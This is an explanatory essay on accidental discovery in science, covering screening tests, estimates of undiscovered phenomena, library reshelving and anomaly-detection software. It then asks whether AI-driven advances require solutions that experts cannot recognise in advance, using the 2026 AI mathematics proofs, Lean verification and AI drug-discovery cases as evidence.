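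Scannell argues that good tests fall out of use because they succeed. Tests on animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure predicted human responses well, so companies used them to find effective drugs. Those drugs are now cheap generics, and there is little profit in looking for more. Companies have moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the laboratory tests are much worse. A company that develops a better test also can't keep most of the benefit, because once an early trial in patients proves that a mechanism works, competitors can make their own drugs that use it.

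This plausibly explains how mass screening could become so cheap without making drugs cheaper to discover, but it is still a hypothesis. Companies rarely measure how well their tests predict results in patients, because they drop most candidates after a poor score and never learn how those would have done.

A test that better predicts benefit for one disease helps a company develop a treatment for it, but does not necessarily reveal an unexpected use for another disease. Tests in living animals and patients are slow, but they can show effects that researchers were not looking for.

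### Estimating how many surprises are left

The number of surprises also depends on how many there are to find. Martin Harwit, who linked astronomical discoveries to new technology, estimated that total from how often astronomers rediscover the same things. Astronomy's *Discovering the path to discovery* (2005) explains his reasoning with baseball cards. At the start of the season, nearly every card a collector gets is new. Duplicates become more common as the collection grows, and the collector can estimate the size of the full set from how often they appear.

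Suppose two collectors each have 40 different cards, drawn at random from the same set, and 10 cards appear in both collections. The second collector then has a quarter of the first collector's cards, which suggests that 40 cards are about a quarter of the set. The full set would contain about 160 cards, and the two collectors together have 70 of them, or 44%.

Harwit similarly thought astronomers had probably found between a third and half of the major phenomena, and that finding the rest might take many centuries.

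The calculation assumes that every phenomenon is equally easy to find. Astronomers are much more likely to find something bright and common twice than something faint and rare, so repeat discoveries may make the total number of phenomena look smaller than it is. They also provide no information about phenomena that no existing telescope can detect. The result also depends on what counts as a separate "major phenomenon". Harwit's figure is therefore a rough guide, but it gives some reason to expect many more surprises.

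It also suggests when repeating the same kind of search will yield few new surprises. Suppose a type of experiment can reveal 20 different surprises, all equally easy to find. Five finds will include about 4.5 different surprises on average, and 50 finds will include about 18.5. Another tenfold increase, to 500 finds, adds one or two more.

### When libraries moved their journals

Trying a different kind of search might bring more surprises than repeating an old one. This is hard to test with scientists because those who choose to read widely may differ in other ways from those who don't. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which librarians changed what scientists came across for reasons unrelated to the research.

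Before about 1981, North American research libraries generally shelved journals alphabetically by title, but placed those named after an organisation under the organisation's name. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* was therefore shelved among titles beginning with "American". New cataloguing rules ended the exception, and the journal moved to J. A doctor looking for it would then walk past different journals, which might be about mathematics or any other subject.

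Nahm and colleagues found that the rule affected 601 of 9,750 journals. They compared about 2.4 million publications from 115 universities before and after the libraries adopted it. When a journal they used moved, scientists became less likely to cite the journals that had stood next to it and more likely to cite those next to its new position. In the years after the change, they were also 1 to 5 percentage points more likely to cite a journal they had never cited before, compared with a usual rate of about 69%.

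The change did not make research more innovative on average. To measure this, Nahm and colleagues counted a paper as innovative if later researchers tended to cite it without also citing the older work it was based on.

The average did not show a difference between two kinds of scientist. People often quote Louis Pasteur's remark that chance favours the prepared mind, but they disagree about whether preparation means openness or experience. Nahm and colleagues measured openness by how much a scientist had previously cited work outside his or her main field, and depth of experience by the share of the scientist's own papers that were in one field.

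After the change, the most open scientists became 3.3 percentage points more likely than the least open to publish an innovative paper. Scientists with deep experience in one field did not benefit. They became relatively less likely to cite unfamiliar journals and more likely to cite familiar ones, perhaps because their usual journals were now harder to find, so they relied on articles they already had.

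The comparison between the most and least open scientists uses the extremes of the scale, so the difference between two typical scientists would be smaller. Nahm and colleagues knew the exact year of the change for only 49 of the 115 libraries and assumed 1981 for the others. The results were similar without the libraries whose year was assumed, but nearly 88% of the universities in the main sample changed in the same year. If something else began to favour open scientists around 1981, its effect would be hard to separate from that of the shelves.

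In the model's terms, the new shelves increased the number of chance encounters, but only some scientists used them. Finding an unfamiliar journal is also a much milder surprise than finding a mould that kills bacteria, so the study may not apply to the most important accidental discoveries.

### Searching telescope data for anomalies

Astronomers now collect too much data to spot surprises by eye. Jocelyn Bell found pulsars by going through her own charts, but the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is expected to detect more than 10 million changes in the sky each night. At one second per detection, a person working nonstop would need almost four months to check one night's data.

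Astronomers therefore use software to pick out unusual objects. *SNAD* searched about 26.5 million light curves, which are records of how an object's brightness changes over time. The program learned from astronomers' judgements during the search, and the astronomers examined 2,100 of the objects it flagged as unusual. Of these, 104 (5%) resembled supernovae, or exploding stars, and 57 of those were new to the international register of such events.

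The software reduced the work more than ten-thousandfold, but it mostly found new examples of a known kind of object. *SNAD* calls these "rare-knowns", as opposed to "unknown-unknowns", which no theory predicts. A search of about 100 million image cutouts from the Hubble archive by O'Ryan and Gómez also found mostly known types of object, including 417 merging or interacting galaxies, 86 possible gravitational lenses and 18 "jellyfish" galaxies, which trail streams of gas.

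Many unusual results are errors. In one of the SNAD team's earlier searches, 68% of the outliers came from errors in the images or the processing. These errors were too varied to remove with one rule, so the team collected examples and trained another program to recognise them.

Software has also helped astronomers find what may be a completely new kind of object. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) describes SAURON, a radio source shaped like a lopsided ring that does not resemble any known object. It may be left over from the merger of two giant black holes, but astronomers do not yet know what produces it. They found it with Astronomaly, a program that moves objects up a list if they are similar to ones a scientist has rated as interesting.

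What such a program can find depends on how it describes the data. An early version of Astronomaly described galaxies by their shape, so it could not have picked out one with an ordinary shape and a strange colour. Neural networks can learn their own descriptions, but these have caused other problems:

- One network learned to predict how the brightness of an object would change, so that astronomers could look for objects that broke the pattern. It was so flexible that it could fit almost anything, and hardly any object stood out.
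- Other networks grouped odd galaxies close together, in the middle of the ordinary ones. A program that looked for isolated objects would have missed them.

Lochner's answer is to train the program directly on what a scientist finds interesting, instead of having it look for what is statistically unusual. This makes it much better at ignoring faults. But the scientist has not yet seen the discovery, so the program may also learn to ignore things the scientist would wrongly dismiss, as Bell's supervisor at first dismissed her pulsar signal. Lochner thinks a program can learn a more general sense of what is interesting and suggest objects the user would not have considered, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

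### When scale helps

Running more experiments helps most when the candidates include one that works and the test can detect it. Both were true of Waksman's early searches of soil for antibiotics and of the RECOVERY trial of existing drugs for COVID-19. When the test is poor, as in Alzheimer's research, a larger search mainly produces more false leads.

The variety of experiments matters more than their number in producing surprises, as the history of new telescopes also suggests. But even varied results are of little use unless someone has the time and freedom to follow up the strange ones.

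What a laboratory should change depends on how its experiments are failing. A laboratory that keeps rediscovering what is already known needs different experiments, and one whose promising results fail in patients needs a better test. If no one is examining the unexplained results a laboratory already has, running more trials will only produce more of them.

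## Whether AI-driven progress must rely on unanticipated solutions

AI systems can search far faster than people can, but speed helps less if the answers lie off the routes that experts know. One argument about this has four steps:

1. Major advances have often come by routes that nobody foresaw.
2. An AI system that transformed science or medicine would have to make advances of that kind.
3. It would therefore have to find unanticipated solutions.
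4. People cannot easily judge such solutions before trying them, so they would have to take much of the system's work on trust.

The argument uses "unanticipated" in two senses. The historical record mainly shows that nobody had proposed the route to the solution. The conclusion about trust requires a stronger sense, that experts would not have expected the solution to work even if someone had shown it to them.

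### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

The strong form of this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on Arbital, a website he helped to found, starts with a milder kind of unpredictability. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it. A program can also surprise people without being cleverer than they are, by searching options that people find hard to examine. This can explain most anecdotes about surprising algorithms.

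Strong uncontainability requires the system to know facts that people do not. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might have thought of running river water over nearby surfaces. They would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect unanticipated solutions from a very capable AI. First, some subjects, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood. Second, people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although people in both centuries had the same kind of brain, so it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter.

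He also gives reasons for doubt. Chemists understand reactions well enough to rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents, however clever the person trying. The apparent absence of alien visitors is weak evidence that even very advanced civilisations cannot do certain things, such as travel faster than light.

The example works only until someone switches the air conditioner on, because a medieval householder who felt the room cool would be convinced without knowing any physics. A solution that experts cannot recognise in advance is therefore a problem mainly when people cannot try it safely, or when a trial would miss the harm, as with thalidomide.

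### Deep and shallow problem-solving

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo debated the dangers of AI and discussed what kind of thinking a system needs to solve hard problems. Yudkowsky distinguished shallow patterns, which a system memorises in huge numbers, from deep ones, which also work on problems unlike those it has seen. He thought GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, relied on shallow patterns.

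Even so, he thought a system might achieve a lot in mathematics using shallow patterns. It might prove the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, by combining a vast memory with a very long search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure this would work. Ngo was imagining a system that understood mathematics better than people but perhaps knew little else.

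They agreed that science is harder, and discussed three reasons:

- A computer can check a proof, but people have to judge a scientific answer.
- A scientist has to invent hypotheses about the real world.
- Many questions also require a scientist to design an experiment that gives different results depending on which hypothesis is true.

Ngo replied that contact with the real world is a matter of degree, since some problems in physics are barely distinguishable from mathematics. Yudkowsky thought the amount of contact mattered less than the abilities required. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for millions.

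An AI that needs unanticipated solutions does not necessarily need deep understanding. A shallow search can find something nobody expected, as the screening of soil for antibiotics did. Deep thinking, in turn, may lead to a plan that every specialist would approve, so it does not always produce an unanticipated solution.

### How far the historical record supports the argument

Of the 53 cases scored so far on the four questions, 23 were reached by a route that nobody foresaw. In 17 of those, the result was not clearly a goal of the research. The other six solved a problem that researchers had already set themselves, but experts would probably have rejected the solution beforehand in only three of them (chlordiazepoxide, beta-blockers for heart failure and high-temperature superconductors). The cases are not a random sample, so they are weak evidence about science as a whole. Among these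 cases, though, solutions to a set problem that experts would probably have rejected are much rarer than surprises in general.

Many of the surprises were also facts about nature rather than clever plans. Röntgen discovered X-rays when he noticed a glowing screen, without having planned a way to see through flesh. An AI that runs experiments will presumably come across such facts too, but people can look at the same results. The danger Yudkowsky describes would arise if the AI learned these facts and people did not.

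Nor do people have to predict a result in order to confirm it, as the testing of Salvarsan showed.

Past discoveries may also have depended on luck because too few good researchers were looking, and Amodei (2024) makes a version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, mostly new tools and techniques, and that these arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. His evidence is that a few people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many of the discoveries, including CRISPR, could have come years earlier.

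Repeated success suggests skill, but a scientist who makes one great discovery also gets more money, better students and more attention for the next one. PCR is a better example of an avoidable delay than CRISPR, which still needed years of experiments.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replies to Amodei that biologists cannot predict the results of even simple experiments. They cannot tell whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a cress plant's gene without trying it. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to learn that a project was failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction.

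Better reasoning alone would probably not have revealed the gasket. Unpredictable results like these slow biology down, but they do not make an AI's proposals incomprehensible. Any biologist can understand a plan to put a plant gene into a bacterium without knowing how it will turn out.

A weaker form of the argument still holds despite these objections, for two reasons. First, planned work has often depended on earlier surprises, as fluoxetine depended on iproniazid and imipramine. An AI system limited to the approaches known in 1950 might have designed excellent sedatives but never found an antidepressant. Researchers today can build on many past surprises, but nobody knows how much more progress they will yield.

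Second, history may be a poor guide to how a more capable AI would search for solutions. People stick to established methods partly because pursuing a strange idea can take years and ruin a career. A system that can try thousands of strange ideas with little effort may find one that works before any conventional approach does, even on problems that conventional methods could eventually solve.

### Famous problems in mathematics

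Most of the evidence on this question comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved many of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October alone.

Famous open problems are foreseen goals, because a problem becomes famous only after someone has stated it and others have failed to solve it. Solving one therefore cannot show that an AI system would find something nobody had asked about. The successes are also only some of the problems attempted. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems "without success", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

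Most of the answers were the ones specialists expected. Bernhard Riemann wrote in 1859 that his hypothesis about the zeros of a certain function was "very probable", and in November 2026 Anthropic's models proved a general form of it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the result. In 2009, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about quantum computing. An AI proved it, which ruled out a type of quantum speed-up that most specialists already doubted, according to *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026).

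Some answers were unexpected. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a positive answer to a question he and Greg Kuperberg had asked in 2007, whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. Most specialists had expected the answer to be no.

### The Unique Games proof

The methods surprised specialists more than the answers did. The Unique Games Conjecture states, roughly, that when a problem has many constraints that must hold at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find. It had been one of the most famous questions in theoretical computer science, and specialists disagreed about whether it was true.

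Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's paper on the evening it appeared, and her husband, Aaronson, published her text messages about it. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a way of writing down a proposed solution so that a few random checks will expose a false one. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and that this code was neither of the two a specialist would have expected. She also complained that the paper used earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results.

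Her first impressions may partly reflect how badly the paper was written. But she found much of the proof unclear even with all of it in front of her, so she would hardly have expected an outline to work. On that evidence, the proof is close to the strong form of an unanticipated solution.

The problem may not have required an unanticipated solution. Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. Human researchers were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of OpenAI's proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, on 11 September, and that three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. An AI's solution may be strange simply because the AI finished before people could find a more natural one.

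### Multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication provides better evidence that progress required a new approach. The obvious way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger grid reduces the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later researchers brought it down to about 2.371, and many hoped to reach 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) said that the method behind decades of improvements had reached its limit with that year's record. Experts therefore knew they needed another approach but didn't know what it was.

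On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. It started from the multiplication of polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2*z* + *z*². Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version whose main trick is fairly simple. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial *A* by each of three others, *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃. We first multiply *A* by two differences, *P*₁ − *zP*₂ and *P*₂ − *zP*₃, then shift the second result by one place and add:

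*A*(*P*₁ − *zP*₂) + *zA*(*P*₂ − *zP*₃) = *AP*₁ − *z*²*AP*₃

The middle terms cancel. With a longer chain of *c* differences, the two remaining terms are far enough apart not to overlap, so we can read off *AP*₁ and work out the other products from it. That gives *c* + 1 products for *c* multiplications. This alone doesn't reduce the work, because the differences are slightly longer than the original polynomials. But the construction also fills the empty space between the two remaining terms with part of one more product, which makes *c* + 2 results for *c* multiplications.

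Pass repeats the trick in many variables and gets as close as desired to the exponent

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

| *c* | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |
| Without limit | 2.25 |

When *c* is large, the two logarithms are close to 3/*c* and 2/*c*, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. Even *c* = 10 beats the earlier record. The method has no practical use, because it would save time only on impossibly large grids.

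Aaronson calls the approach completely different from the earlier one. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, also say that it uses new ideas. Yet they had re-proved and extended the result within three weeks, and Pass's version followed eight days later. Mathematicians had missed this route for decades but could follow it quickly once they saw it. Amanov and colleagues also showed that this proof's ingredients could not give an exponent below 9/4.

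That left open whether some other method could do better. On 24 November OpenAI proved that none can. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that if a faster method existed, one could use it to keep shrinking certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate proof shows that these networks cannot shrink beyond a certain point, so no faster method exists. Researchers who wanted to know the true exponent got their answer, but many of them had been trying to reach a value that turned out to be impossible.

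### Missed routes and independent proofs

Other results support Amodei's view that some discoveries were within reach of a better search. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine notes that the disproof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that people substantially improved the result within weeks. In August, Yuen (2026) expressed astonishment in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* at a "simple, easy-to-describe" example of a non-sofic group, a mathematical object that researchers had long wondered about but never found.

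On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture is that computing the permanent of a grid of numbers is much harder than computing the determinant, a similar calculation. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the companies proved different lower bounds on the difficulty, so their proofs are probably different. As with Lauterbur and Mansfield's work on MRI, getting two results at almost the same time suggests that the solution was within reach of more than one searcher. But AI models learn from much of the same literature, so they are less independent than two people in different countries.

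### Checking a proof nobody understands

Aaronson wrote on 7 October that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results so far. People could still be confident in some of them because OpenAI had written those proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof of the general Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break.

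People still have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement, but that is much easier than following the proof. Maier describes the file that states the matrix multiplication result as short and readable. Mistakes can get through when a computer hasn't checked the proof. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers that it had not checked in Lean, after someone found a sign error.

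In mathematics, therefore, people can use solutions they would never have recognised in advance. Yudkowsky considered this kind of case easier in 2021, although AI has gone well beyond the single theorem he imagined. We cannot tell from the proofs whether the models found them by shallow or deep thinking. Moshkovitz's strange new code seems unlikely to be a memorised pattern, but a long enough search could have assembled it from familiar parts.

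### Proteins and drugs

AI's best-known success in biology also had a clear goal and a good test. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Scientists had tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence, and since 1994 they had run a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement.

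Other teams were already using neural networks and comparing related proteins from different species, so the broad approach was familiar, but the size of the improvement was a surprise. AlphaFold 2 was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over several decades. Nobody can follow its calculations in detail, but the contest gave biologists good reason to trust the results.

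Drugs take longer to test. Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. One program identified a protein called TNIK as a target, and another generated candidate molecules to block it. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, the 18 who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml. These groups are too small to show how well the drug works, and the trial mainly tested safety. TNIK was an unusual choice of target, although earlier research had linked it to signals involved in scarring, and the rest of the process was ordinary target-based discovery.

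Two systems announced in 2025 propose hypotheses instead of molecules. Google's AI co-scientist uses several copies of a language model to suggest, criticise and rank ideas. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria. His team had spent years working out that these pieces of DNA use tails from different viruses, but had not yet published the answer. The system ranked this idea first after two days. The result was impressive, but the team had already reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, so only part of the answer was unpublished. The team also recognised the idea at once because it had already reached the same answer.

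FutureHouse's system, Robin, looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. It suggested helping retinal cells clear away debris, and proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan. People ran the experiments, and the drug increased this activity in cells. Other researchers had already studied the same class of drug in retinal cells. Tests on cells cannot show whether ripasudil helps patients.

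Experts could have recognised all of these medical ideas as possible solutions. Most resemble the search for new uses of old drugs, and even halicin, the antibacterial compound that a neural network identified, came from a list of existing chemicals. This is evidence against the claim that useful AI research must depend on solutions experts cannot recognise. It is weaker evidence about transformative research, because neither rentosertib nor ripasudil has changed how doctors treat these diseases.

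If an AI proposed a treatment as strange as the code in the Unique Games proof, no computer could verify in advance that it would work. Researchers would have to test it in cells, then animals, then a few patients. They would also have to choose it over more familiar candidates for the same funding, and it could meet resistance, as beta-blockers for heart failure did.

### Scoring the AI results

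For the mathematical results, the third question is whether experts would have expected an outline of the proof to work before anyone had checked it. The last column covers importance in science as well as practical use.

| Result | Foreseen goal | Foreseen route | Recognisable in advance | Foreseen use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Unique Games proof | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
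| Matrix multiplication: exponent at most 9/4 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication: exponent at least 9/4 | Partly | No | Probably not | Partly |
| Rentosertib | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not yet in use |
| AI co-scientist on viral tails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robin's proposal of ripasudil | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not yet in use |

The proof that the exponent is at most 9/4 gets a "partly" on the third question because specialists absorbed it quickly, although none of them had thought of it. The proof that the exponent is at least 9/4 gets a "probably not" because many experts believed the statement was false. The goal of this second proof was "partly" foreseen because experts wanted to find the exponent but mostly hoped for a different number.
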